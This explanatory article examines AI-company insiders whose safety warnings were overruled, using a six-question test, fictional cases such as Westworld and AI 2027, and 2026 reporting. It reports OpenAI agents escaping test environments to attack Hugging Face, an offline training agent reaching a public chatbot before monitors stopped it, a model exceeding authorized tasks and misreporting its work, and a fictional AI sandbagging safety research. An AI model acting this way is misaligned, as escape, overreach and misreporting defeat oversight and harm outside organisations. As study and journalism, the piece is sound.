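# Insiders who warned about AI, were overruled and were later proved right: the story and the record

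## Who counts as a dissenting insider, and what counts as being proved right

A dissenting insider is someone who objects on safety grounds to a decision made by the organisation they work for. Staff at companies that build artificial intelligence have been doing this since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In the familiar account, they foresee a failure, their managers overrule them, and the failure then happens. This is a common plot in fiction, but it is also a claim about real companies that anyone can compare with the record.

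In late September 2026 The New York Times reported a case that seems to fit the account closely. According to the article, which DT Next ran in India as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no new security protocols. Months later OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models. An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

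The story may be true, but "insider", "ignored" and "proved right" are all loose terms, and whether the claim holds depends on how they are defined.

### Four kinds of dissenter

The two employees who wrote those emails are dissenting insiders in the strict sense. They stayed in their jobs, objected specifically to how the company was running its tests, and raised this with people who could have changed it.

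Resigning in order to speak freely is good evidence that a person was worried, but weaker evidence that anyone overruled them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million of equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a rival developer, warning that neither company was acting responsibly (Slashdot, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026). His warning was about the two companies' general conduct, so it doesn't identify a decision that somebody refused to change.

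Most people use "whistleblower" to mean an insider who takes a concern to a regulator, the press or the public, but scholars have never agreed on a definition. Near and Miceli's 1985 definition, quoted in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*, covers disclosure "to persons or organizations that may be able to effect action", which would include an email to one's own boss. The same text also gives a narrower definition that requires the person to go "outside the normal channels". Hersh (2023), in *Whistleblowers Heroes or Traitors*, notes that writers still disagree on whether a disclosure has to be external and unauthorised. De Maria, in *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters*, allows internal whistleblowing but separates the lone discloser from the group that protests together. By that standard, the 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*,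 signed by 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was a protest. The narrow sense is the useful one here because the wide one would not distinguish arguing with a manager from calling a reporter.

A tester can be a dissenting insider by any ordinary standard and still have no legal standing as a whistleblower. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that many existing protections cover reports of lawbreaking, while a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety protocol may break no law. California has since passed an AI safety law with whistleblower provisions, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). A bill in the US Congress would protect employees and contractors who report a company's failure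 to respond properly to a specific danger. It was still pending in November 2026, according to *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (The Legal 500, 2026).

Outside critics are a different case from dissenting insiders. On the day the Times article appeared, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), called the same events "exactly the nightmare I have been warning about for the last three years". He may well have been right about the danger, but he had no part in OpenAI's decisions, so nobody there overruled him, and his record doesn't show how the company treats its own staff. Kokotajlo, whom the Times quoted on the breakout, was also an outside critic by then, though he had once been an insider.

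It is safer to classify acts than people, because people often move from internal dissent to whistleblowing. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 well-known whistleblowers across 15 industries. At least 90% were employees of the organisation they reported. Half made their first report internally, and at least 83% made their last one to an outside party. The two OpenAI employees followed the same path, dissenting internally by email and later blowing the whistle to reporters.

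In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin lists staff who object, staff who quit, investigative journalists and outside advocates together, because he wants more pressure on the companies and all four groups apply it. That grouping suits his purpose, but judging whether insiders foresaw a failure requires treating the four groups separately.

### Six questions for a claimed case

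1. Did the warning come before the event?
2. Did it reach someone able to act?
3. Did it name the failure?
4. Did the person with the power to act refuse the change it asked for?
5. Did the named failure occur?
6. Would the requested change have prevented or reduced it?

An invented example shows how they work. A week before a medical chatbot launches, a tester finds that when a parent enters a child's weight without a unit, the program treats it as kilograms. A 44-pound child weighs 20 kilograms and, at 15 milligrams of a certain painkiller per kilogram, should get 300 milligrams. If the parent enters "44", the chatbot recommends 660. The tester emails the head of product about the fault and asks him to hold the launch until the entry form makes parents choose a unit. He replies that afternoon that the launch date won't change and the fix can wait for the next release. Six weeks after that,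 a mother types "44", follows the advice for two days, and her child ends up in hospital.

The answer to all six questions is yes. Small changes to the facts show how easily it could have been no.

A contemporaneous record is an email, memo, message or minute that someone made before anyone knew the outcome. If the tester had sent no email, and had only told colleagues after the accident that she saw it coming, there would be no such record. Her memory might be accurate, or it might be partly shaped by hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once it is known, and nobody could tell which. Real cases differ in how well the warnings are documented. The Times reporters saw the OpenAI employees' messages, but The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* attributes a separate set of warnings, about lax protection of company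 secrets, to five people familiar with the matter.

A warning was overruled if it reached someone with the power to act on it, and that person went ahead without making the change the insider asked for. A tester who complained only to another tester over lunch would not count, because her warning never reached anyone who could overrule it.

Specificity is how narrowly a warning states what will fail, how, and under what conditions. Her email stated all three, warning that the chatbot would read pounds as kilograms and give a dose more than twice too large whenever a parent left out the unit. If she had written only that the chatbot "isn't safe for children", almost any accident would have made the warning true. Some warnings are so unspecific that no single event could confirm or refute them. Portfolio's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026), a Hungarian survey of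 insiders' warnings, includes the personal estimate of Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, that the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade is above ten per cent. Humanity's survival to 2036 would not show he was wrong, since an estimate somewhat above ten per cent still makes survival the likelier result. Such an estimate may be worth taking very seriously, but the six questions are of little use in judging it.

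Now suppose the mother had correctly typed "20 kilograms" and the chatbot had made up a dose. The child suffers the same injury, but from a fault the tester never mentioned, so the tester would not have been proved right. Vindication requires a later event of the kind the warning described, arising from the cause it named. The warnings about OpenAI's secrets raise this difficulty. According to The Indian Express, staff had argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily get sensitive technical information, for instance because anyone with access to the company's code could see the details of many projects. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Several former employees were not surprised. A possible leak to people with foreign connections is the kind of harm staff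 had warned about. The route matches their warning much less well, because stricter access to code does not keep a recording device out of a meeting room. According to a court filing, the engineer had also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' travel to Saudi Arabia, which is closer to what staff had complained about.

The sixth question gets the least attention. The mother might instead have photographed a clinic letter giving the weight as "44", and the chatbot might have taken the number from the picture and read pounds as kilograms, as the tester had warned. The compulsory unit the tester wanted on the entry form would not have helped, because the mother would never have used the form. The tester would still count as vindicated, because she was right about the danger. But the head of product's refusal would have made no difference to the child, and the familiar account depends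 on it making one.

The six questions leave out what happened to the tester afterwards, because a company's treatment of a dissenter doesn't show whether the dissenter was right. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation, and punished dissenters naturally earn sympathy. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the reason for her dismissal, it doesn't settle whether her objection to the launch was sound.

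The OpenAI emails about testing do fairly well. They came before the breakout and reached top executives, who declined to slow the tests. The third and fifth questions are harder, because the employees' concern, as the Times describes it, was about a missing safeguard, and poor monitoring can lead to many failures besides a breakout. A later incident, summarised in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, provides a little indirect evidence on the sixth question. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, found a way to reach a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Monitoring of that sort can cut an escape short, although it didn't prevent this one.

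### The warnings nobody hears about

A manager can heed or overrule a warning, and the predicted harm may or may not follow, so the tester's case could have ended in four ways.

| | The harm follows | No harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| Overruled | The chatbot launches on time, a mother types "44", and her child ends up in hospital. | The chatbot launches on time, and every parent happens to give a unit. |
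| Heeded | The launch slips and the form gets a compulsory unit, but a mother uploads a photograph of a letter and the child still gets 660 milligrams. | The launch slips, the form gets a compulsory unit, and no child comes to harm. |

The familiar story comes entirely from the top left. In the top right, the tester's email stays in an archive and she looks like a worrier, though the fault she found was real. If a fault like hers injures somebody in one launch out of twenty, then on average nineteen out of twenty testers who report it and are overruled will seem to have been wrong. The bottom left is harder to tell as a story, because the company listened and the harm happened anyway.

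A safety team wants to be in the bottom-right cell, but there no disaster happens that could prove anybody right. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to do and sometimes misreported what it had done. The company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar". An Anthropic spokesperson has likewise said, according to Portfolio, that the company delayed the early training of a recent model to strengthen safety. Either decision may have averted something serious, or may only have caused a delay. Outsiders have only the companies' word for what they found, and no accident to compare it with.

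This is a selection effect, a distortion that occurs because some cases are more likely to be noticed than others. It affects research as well as journalism. Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers. They say they would have liked to include reports that achieved nothing and wrongdoing that nobody reported, but that such cases often stay hidden. A list of vindicated dissenters, however long, therefore can't be used to work out the base rate, the share of all comparable warnings that prove right.

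Some warnings cannot be classified yet. In November 2026, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios that they feared unreleased models were advancing faster than the means of controlling them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Portfolio comments that the same report contains no comparable measurements of how control has changed, which makes the fears hard to assess from outside. The warnings are still useful because people can record what the employees predicted before anyone knows the outcome.

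Observers disagree about what the top-left cell means. Some think its cases result from pressure to release products, which leads AI companies to override warnings that then come true. Others think vindication is mostly hindsight, because after almost any disaster a search of the files will turn up someone who worried. A third view is that the individual dissenter matters less than the company's procedures, especially whether staff have a dissent channel, a formal way to contest a decision and receive a required answer.

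## The overruled AI architect in fiction

The oldest version of the overruled insider in fiction is Cassandra, a Trojan princess in Greek myth. In Aeschylus's play *Agamemnon*, first performed in 458 BC, she says that the god Apollo gave her the gift of prophecy and, when she refused to sleep with him, made sure nobody would believe her. She foresees that Agamemnon, the king who has brought her home as a captive, is about to die and that she will die with him. The old men listening to her don't understand the warning until he cries out from inside the palace. In Virgil's *Aeneid*, she also warns the Trojans when they bring in the wooden horse.

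In the myth of Cassandra, a curse explains why the Trojans ignore her warning about the wooden horse, even though they gain nothing by ignoring her. The story needs no later proof because the audience already knows she is right. A writer who recasts her as an AI architect makes her one of the builders of what she warns about. The writer then needs another reason why nobody listened, usually money, and a way to show the audience that she was right, usually a recording.

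Early stories about artificial beings did not feature an overruled architect. World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (2023) traces the tradition of warning from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) to films such as *The Terminator* and *M3GAN*. Shelley's novel has a builder and a written record, since a polar explorer takes down Victor Frankenstein's account in letters home. But Frankenstein works alone, so nobody can overrule him. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", has a company and a written record, the only instructions for making robots. The general manager's wife burns them, and after the robots have killed every human but one, the survivor cannot tell them how to make more.

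### The supervisor in *Westworld* (1973)

Michael Crichton's film *Westworld* is set in Delos, a resort where guests pay $1,000 a day to live among lifelike robots in imitations of the Old West, medieval Europe and ancient Rome. The warning comes in a staff meeting. In Scraps from the Loft's transcript, *Westworld (1973)*, a supervisor reports that the robots used to break down about as often as the computers predicted, at 0.3 malfunctions per 24 hours, and that most of the faults were minor. About six weeks before the meeting, the rate in Roman World began to rise, and it doubled in a week. More of the faults were in the robots' central mechanisms. Staff corrected a humidity problem, but the rate kept climbing, and the malfunctions spread to Medieval World and then to Western World. The supervisor says the pattern resembles an infectious disease.

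His colleagues politely doubt him. One says there are many ways to order the data, and another finds it hard to believe in a disease of machinery. He replies that other computers designed some of these robots and adds, "We don't know exactly how they work."

Then a robot rattlesnake bites a guest. At the next meeting someone proposes closing the resort for a month, and someone else calls that rash. As a compromise, they agree that Delos will say it is overbooked and take no new guests, but let the current guests stay. After a robot serving-maid refuses a guest's advances, against her programming, one of the staff asks whether the resort will shut. A colleague answers that the directors feel closing now "would hurt tourist confidence". Soon afterwards a robot knight kills a guest with a sword.

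Crichton said later that he had meant to warn against corporate greed, but the film only partly supports that reading. Bigliardi (2019), in *We Don't Know Exactly How They Work*, points out that the film never shows an owner of Delos or a board meeting. He thinks the colleagues who overrule the supervisor seem "more unconvinced than profit driven", though he can't say whether they would have been easier to convince if the resort's income had not been at stake. The decision therefore combines honest doubt, a half-measure and a commercial worry that the staff hear about second-hand, which makes it less clear-cut than the usual story of an overruled insider.

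The supervisor is right that the faults are spreading, but he doesn't know why, and the audience never finds out. When the staff finally cut the power, the robots keep running on stored charge, some for up to twelve hours. The control room's electric doors won't open and the people inside suffocate. Nobody in the film reads a written version of the supervisor's analysis, and the audience knows about it only from watching the meeting.

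Whether a warning proves right can depend on what caused the disaster. The later series *Beyond Westworld* (1980) attributes the disaster to Dr Simon Quaid, who had secretly manipulated the robots. If he was responsible, the same guests die and the resort should still have closed, but the theory that a disease was spreading among the machines was wrong.

### Arnold Weber and Elisabet Sobeck

The television series *Westworld*, which began in 2016, gives the dissenter more authority and his opponent a clearer motive. Arnold Weber and Robert Ford together create the park's robots, called hosts. Shortly before the opening, Arnold decides that a host named Dolores has become conscious. According to The Mary Sue's *Westworld's Season 1 Finale, "The Bicameral Mind"*, he tells her that they can't open the park because she is alive, and that the place would be a living hell for her. Arnold is objecting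 to how the hosts will be treated, not predicting that they will hurt the guests.

Arnold could not persuade Ford that the hosts were conscious, as Digital Trends recounts, so he tried to stop the park from opening. He merged Dolores with a new character called Wyatt and had her and another host, Teddy, kill all the other hosts. He then had Dolores shoot him, because Ford could repair hosts but could not bring Arnold back. According to the episode summary on Westworld Wiki, Ford could continue only because a new investor, William, put up the money. Decades later Ford tells Dolores that he hadn't believed the hosts were conscious, then corrects himself and says he couldn't acknowledge it, because doing so would have kept him from opening the park.

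It is often impossible to tell whether a real manager's disagreement is honest or merely convenient, but Ford confesses that his was convenient. Dolores eventually shoots Ford and turns on the guests, but by then Ford has come to agree with Arnold, shown her the gun that killed Arnold and left the choice to her. He says he has spent 35 years correcting his mistake. This is a strange vindication for Arnold, because the massacre is partly Ford's way of making amends rather than the kind of accident a safety warning would describe.

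Of these stories, *Horizon Zero Dawn*, a 2017 video game, has the greediest executive and the vaguest objection. Elisabet Sobeck is chief scientist at Faro Automated Solutions, where she designs robots that repair environmental damage. According to Horizon Wiki, she resigns in 2048, disgusted that the company's founder, Ted Faro, has decided to go into military automation. Faro then develops war robots that copy themselves and can use living matter as fuel. PlayStation's *Horizon Zero Dawn*, the publisher's plot summary, adds that the robots have no override.

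In late 2064 a swarm belonging to the Hartz-Timor Energy Combine stops responding to commands, and Faro begs Sobeck for help. She examines the supposed glitch and finds, according to Horizon Wiki, that the swarm has become an independent entity that answers only to itself. It then strips the Earth of life.

Sixteen years before the swarm, Sobeck objected to making weapons. Blizzard Watch likewise describes her resignation as a response to the move into military robots. If Faro had listened to her, there would have been no swarm, but the same would be true of anyone who had opposed the arms trade on principle. She did not predict the fault, and learned exactly what it was only after it appeared.

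Nobody can stop the swarm in time, so Sobeck's team builds an artificial intelligence called GAIA to shut the robots down after everyone is dead and then bring life back. Faro deletes APOLLO, the archive of human knowledge meant for future generations, and kills the project's leading scientists. He claims to be sparing those generations the knowledge that ruined their predecessors. TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of plot devices, suggests that he more likely wanted to hide that the apocalypse was his fault. A thousand years later Aloy, a young woman GAIA cloned from Sobeck, walks through the ruins and finds out what he did.

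### When the machine gets in the way

In *SOMA*, a 2015 game set in an undersea research station, Johan Ross is a psychologist of artificial intelligence who studies the WAU, the system that runs the station. A comet has wiped out life on the surface. The WAU is meant to preserve human life, and it does so by keeping people going in forms that hardly count as living. Ross decides it must be destroyed. His chief opponent is the WAU rather than an executive with something to gain, and he survives only as one of its half-alive creations. Near the end, the player can poison the WAU as Ross wants or leave it alone. The ending is the same either way, and the player never learns whether destroying the WAU was a good idea.

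Alfred Lanning, the scientist who wrote the Three Laws in the 2004 film *I, Robot*, has even less chance to be overruled, because he can't warn anyone. The laws are supposed to stop robots from harming people, but VIKI, the company's central computer, has concluded that protecting humanity means taking away its freedom, and it watches Lanning closely. He has a robot named Sonny kill him, knowing that his death will bring in Del Spooner, a detective who distrusts robots. He leaves Spooner a hologram with a few recorded answers, and it replies "Revolution" when Spooner at last asks what the Three Laws will lead to.

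For most of the film Spooner suspects Lawrence Robertson, the rich, evasive head of the company, who is about to put a new robot in every home. Anyone who has seen similar films would have reason to suspect him too. Then Spooner finds Robertson dead in his office, killed by VIKI's robots. Robertson wanted to sell robots, but the film never shows Lanning asking him to stop, so strictly speaking nobody overruled Lanning.

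### What the record does for a plot

When a story opens in the ruins, everyone who could explain the disaster is dead, but logs and recordings can explain it instead. They also let the writer decide when each fact comes out. Lanning's hologram will answer only the right question, Dolores remembers the massacre in fragments, and Aloy reaches the ruins in the order that suits the plot. The SF Encyclopedia entry *Horizon Zero Dawn* praises the "hundreds of details and asides" that the designers put in the game's environments and dialogue. Players who find them can enjoy investigating, knowing that the answer is there to find. Investigators of real accidents can't be sure that the records contain an answer, and they have to read many irrelevant messages.

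The record also moves the blame from a machine to a person. Faro's swarm kills everyone, but it makes a poor villain because it makes no choice worth condemning. Blizzard Watch calls Faro the game's true villain and describes him as venal and eager to leave his mark on the world. The audience would pity an executive who made an honest mistake, but it sees Faro as guilty once it knows that somebody warned him.

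The dissenter often also leaves a way to put things right. Sobeck leaves GAIA, and Lanning leaves Sonny, a robot he built to be able to disobey the Three Laws, who helps destroy VIKI. This may be the main reason fictional dissenters are so often the builders. A tester can notice that a system is dangerous, but if the plot needs a secret way to stop it, it needs someone who knows how the system works inside.

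In some stories, a copy of the builder practically serves as the record. Ford makes a host in Arnold's likeness and calls him Bernard, and GAIA makes Aloy from Sobeck's genes. Bernard and Aloy each look like a dead dissenter and discover what that dissenter knew. This device is very effective, and an ordinary company's files contain nothing like it.

### *AI 2027* and its two endings

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three other co-authors, shows two possible decisions and the result of each. They wrote it as a forecast, but it has a plot and characters. A fictional company called OpenBrain relies on an AI system, Agent-4, for most of its research. The company's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is being deceptive. For instance, Agent-4 does better on some AI safety tasks when researchers add random noise to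 its workings, which suggests that it had been putting part of its ability into doing the work badly.

The team wants to put Agent-4 on hold. Someone leaks the team's memo to The New York Times, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide what to do while a Chinese competitor is only a couple of months behind. The reader then chooses an ending. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4 after some quick fixes that make the warning signs go away, and Agent-4's successor eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the committee slows down, brings in outside researchers, confirms that Agent-4 has been misleading everyone and replaces it with systems whose reasoning people can read.

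The memo and the evidence are identical in both endings, so the reader can see what difference the refusal makes. When the committee refuses to pause, the safety team proves right about everything and almost nobody survives. The committee's case for refusing is that the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, and that stopping would hand the lead to China. None of the other stories gives the dissenter's opponents as strong an argument. The second ending avoids the problem by letting the United States stay ahead, but the scenario could as easily have included a third, in which the committee pauses and China's system gets loose instead.

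### What the stories share

The familiar figure that emerges from these works has six features: the dissenter built the system, the warning is exact, one executive rejects it for gain, the record is complete, nobody else gave a warning that turned out wrong, and heeding the dissenter would have worked. Most of the works lack several of these features.

| Work | Did the dissenter build it? | Did the warning name the failure? | Who went ahead? | What survives? | Would heeding it have worked? |
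|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Westworld* (film) | No, he supervises it | It named the spread, but no cause | His colleagues, then the directors | Nothing that anyone finds | Probably |
| *Westworld* (television) | Yes, with Ford | It named the harm to the hosts | Ford | Dolores's memories, and Bernard | Yes, the park would have stayed shut |
| *Horizon Zero Dawn* | She built the earlier robots | No | Faro | Recordings, GAIA and Aloy | Yes |
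| *SOMA* | No, he studies it | Yes | Mainly the WAU itself | Ross, after a fashion | The game leaves it open |
| *I, Robot* | He wrote its laws | Yes | Nobody heard it in time | A hologram and a robot | Nobody got the chance |
| *AI 2027* | Its safety team studied it | Largely | A committee, in one ending | A leaked memo | Yes, in the other ending |

The television series *Westworld* comes closest to showing an AI architect who gives a warning, is overruled and is later proved right, but its warning is about cruelty to machines. No single story contains the complete figure, which people piece together from several.

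The fifth feature is the most consistent but easy to miss: nobody gives a warning that turns out to be wrong. Nobody at Delos writes a memo wrongly predicting that the stagecoach horses will fail first, and Faro has no second scientist who resigned over a danger that never came. Writers have good reason to leave such people out, since each would take up screen time with a disaster that doesn't happen and make the executive's scepticism look more reasonable. But their absence makes listening seem easy, because Ford has only one partner with one objection and doesn't have to choose among forty, as a manager might.

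A writer can supply the sixth feature without effort, because the writer decides whether the dissenter's advice is good. Nobody can check whether closing Delos for a month would have saved the guests, because Delos is fictional.

### Why writers keep returning to the figure

The overruled scientist was a stock character before AI stories took it up. In a study that Bigliardi summarises, Peter Weingart, Claudia Muhl and Petra Pansegrau examined 222 films with scientists in them and found three main types. The most common was the benevolent but naive scientist whose discoveries are misused by a greater power. The others were the mad scientist and the idealist who is easily corrupted. Steven Goldman, whose work Bigliardi also reviews, identifies the scientist's powerlessness before corporations, politicians and armies as a cliché of popular film. Sobeck fits both the benevolent type and Goldman's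 cliché.

The Delos supervisor fits less neatly. Bigliardi finds him neither mad nor corruptible, and hard to call benevolent in the sense the three researchers intend. He sees the supervisor as an early sketch of Ian Malcolm, the mathematician in Crichton's novel *Jurassic Park* (1990), who theorizes that the park's systems will behave unpredictably. The novel also gives the park an owner, the millionaire John Hammond. The 1973 film had no such executive, and its moral was much harder to follow.

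The pattern also suits drama. World Literature Today's essay suggests that people return to stories of rebellious machines partly because stories need conflict. A writer can stage an argument in a meeting room before anything has gone wrong, and that argument gives meaning to the chase once the machine malfunctions. The dissenter can also explain the technology to the audience while appearing to explain it to a boss.

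It is uncertain how much of this readers apply to real companies. Lacy Barca, another of the critics Bigliardi discusses, thinks films influence how the public sees science, and gives children's ideas of it as an example. Barca's claim is about science in general, and a different kind of study would be needed to show that people who grew up on *Westworld* are quicker to believe a resigning engineer. It seems reasonable to guess that they expect a precise warning and a single villain, since the stories simplify those parts most.

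World Literature Today's essay casts more doubt on whether the warnings get through at all. It argues that people in the technology industry remember such stories, but have taken the excitement from them and dismissed the advice. The film director François Truffaut said that every film about war ends up being pro-war, and the essay applies his remark to films about AI. Crichton had some reason to agree. He complained that everyone remembered Yul Brynner as the robot gunman who runs amok, though Crichton thought his film was just as much about the scene in which people discuss whether to close the resort.

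## The view that AI companies override warnings that come true

People who hold this view think real AI companies have had meetings much like the one at Delos, with much the same result. In their account, which doesn't require executives to be wicked, the people who work on a system learn about its dangers first, the executives above them gain by moving fast, and confidentiality rules keep the argument private until something goes wrong.

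The insiders' best-known statement is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published on 4 June 2024. According to Time, its 13 signatories were all current or former employees of AI companies, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The letter appeared a few weeks after Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI, resigned, complaining that products were taking priority over safety. The signatories explained why the public hears so few warnings, but did not warn about any particular model.

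### What insiders know, and what their employers gain

The signatories wrote that AI companies have much non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the various risks are. They said the companies then had only weak duties to share some of this with governments, and none to share any with civil society.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how long a company can know about a warning sign before the public does. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Around the end of May, one of the company's teams had seen AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) going on the internet without permission. The public learned about this three months later, after the attack was over.

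Executives can read the same reports as their staff, so the staff's knowledge doesn't explain why an executive would overrule them. People who hold this view explain it by the company's interests. An executive could believe a warning and still overrule it because the company would bear only part of the harm. Suppose that finishing a set of safety checks would delay a launch and cost a company $20 million, while skipping them would create a 5% chance of an accident that does $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million, so the checks are worth doing. But if the company would pay for only a fifth of the damage, and strangers would bear the rest, skipping the checks would cost the company an expected $10 million and save it $20 million.

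Those figures are invented, and the real sums can be far larger. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November 2026, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which was campaigning against the company's conduct.

Some OpenAI staff say they have seen this incentive at work. In the story that The Indian Express carried, the people who described years of security complaints said employees had taken them to top leaders and the board. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Elana Widmann, a spokesperson, answered that OpenAI invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme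 is working. In August, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security, which suggests that the company could have found people for this work earlier.

Executives also have something to lose by overruling their staff. Wiblin, who wants employees to object more, argues that AI companies fear being seen as the bad guys by their own people, because that would make it harder to keep and hire talent. He also says many people at these companies sincerely want to do the right thing. So although commercial pressure makes overruling more likely in general, it doesn't prove that a particular warning was sound or that a particular refusal to heed one was greedy.

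### Why the objections stay out of sight

The signatories of the 2024 letter said that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns, except to the companies that might be failing to address them. The list of names supports this, since all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The only current employee who gave a name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

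They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. A company would not use contracts to forbid criticism about risk, or punish critics by taking away money they had already earned.
2. It would give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It would let staff raise concerns in public, provided that they protected trade secrets.
4. It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

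The signatories limited the fourth principle, which sounds the most radical. They accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns, staff should try it before going public.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at an outside safety group (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

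OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, two of whom had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the company's safety bodies, they wrote that staff used to disagree openly and consult outside experts, and that former colleagues were now afraid to. If they are right, OpenAI will hear fewer objections and the public will hear fewer still. But neither side has pointed to a decision that OpenAI made over the three's objections, so their dismissal, though evidence about secrecy, doesn't count as a case of an overruled warning.

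Even outside assessors face limits on what they can pass on. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

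This secrecy probably keeps many overruled warnings from becoming public. It also hides warnings that managers heeded and warnings that were mistaken, so it is no reason to think that most of the hidden warnings would have come true.

### Kokotajlo and Coxon

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, and his refusal to promise never to disparage the company did much to expose such agreements. In 2021 he published an essay predicting what AI would look like in 2026, and Kevin Roose of The New York Times later called a number of its predictions prescient. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said his central estimate for when AI would match people at most intellectual work had moved to the 2030s.

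Kokotajlo blames the Hugging Face attack on "very bad security, and also sloppy model training practices" at OpenAI, and thinks other AI companies are not much better. His forecasting record is a good reason to listen to him, but publishing a forecast is different from making a request that a manager turns down. Most of what is publicly known about his time at OpenAI concerns the contract.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He wrote that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, and that they were racing to build AI that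 was far more capable than people and could improve itself.

According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, Coxon moved to Anthropic in May because he believed it was more open about safety than OpenAI. Before leaving the company, he told his bosses that he was worried. He also considered taking a safety role, but decided that even this "felt like being complicit in the race". What he asked his bosses to change and how they answered are not public.

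Many of his colleagues agreed with him. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote in an internal chat, according to the New York Times report that The Irish Times republished. Workers at several AI companies began urging top executives to pause. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said publicly that employees tend to be more worried the more senior they are, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

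Marks's remark doesn't fit the familiar story in which a company's leaders refuse to believe the warning. Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay saying that companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that his company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Yet the companies feared that an agreement to pause might break competition law, and that Chinese start-ups would overtake them.

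A supporter of the view can answer that companies override warnings because of competition. Each executive may share the employees' fears but go ahead anyway because rival companies will. This is probably the most convincing version of the view, since it doesn't require anyone to be stupid or dishonest. It is also the least like fiction, because replacing one greedy executive would change very little.

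The attack on Hugging Face can't vindicate Coxon, because it came before his warning and helped prompt it. He said such incidents had increased his worry until "eventually it kind of snapped". On 5 October he told a New York City Council hearing, "We do not know how to control any AI system yet". According to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*, he said an emergency off-switch might help in the short term but that the industry needed some kind of slowdown. Kokotajlo testified at the same hearing.

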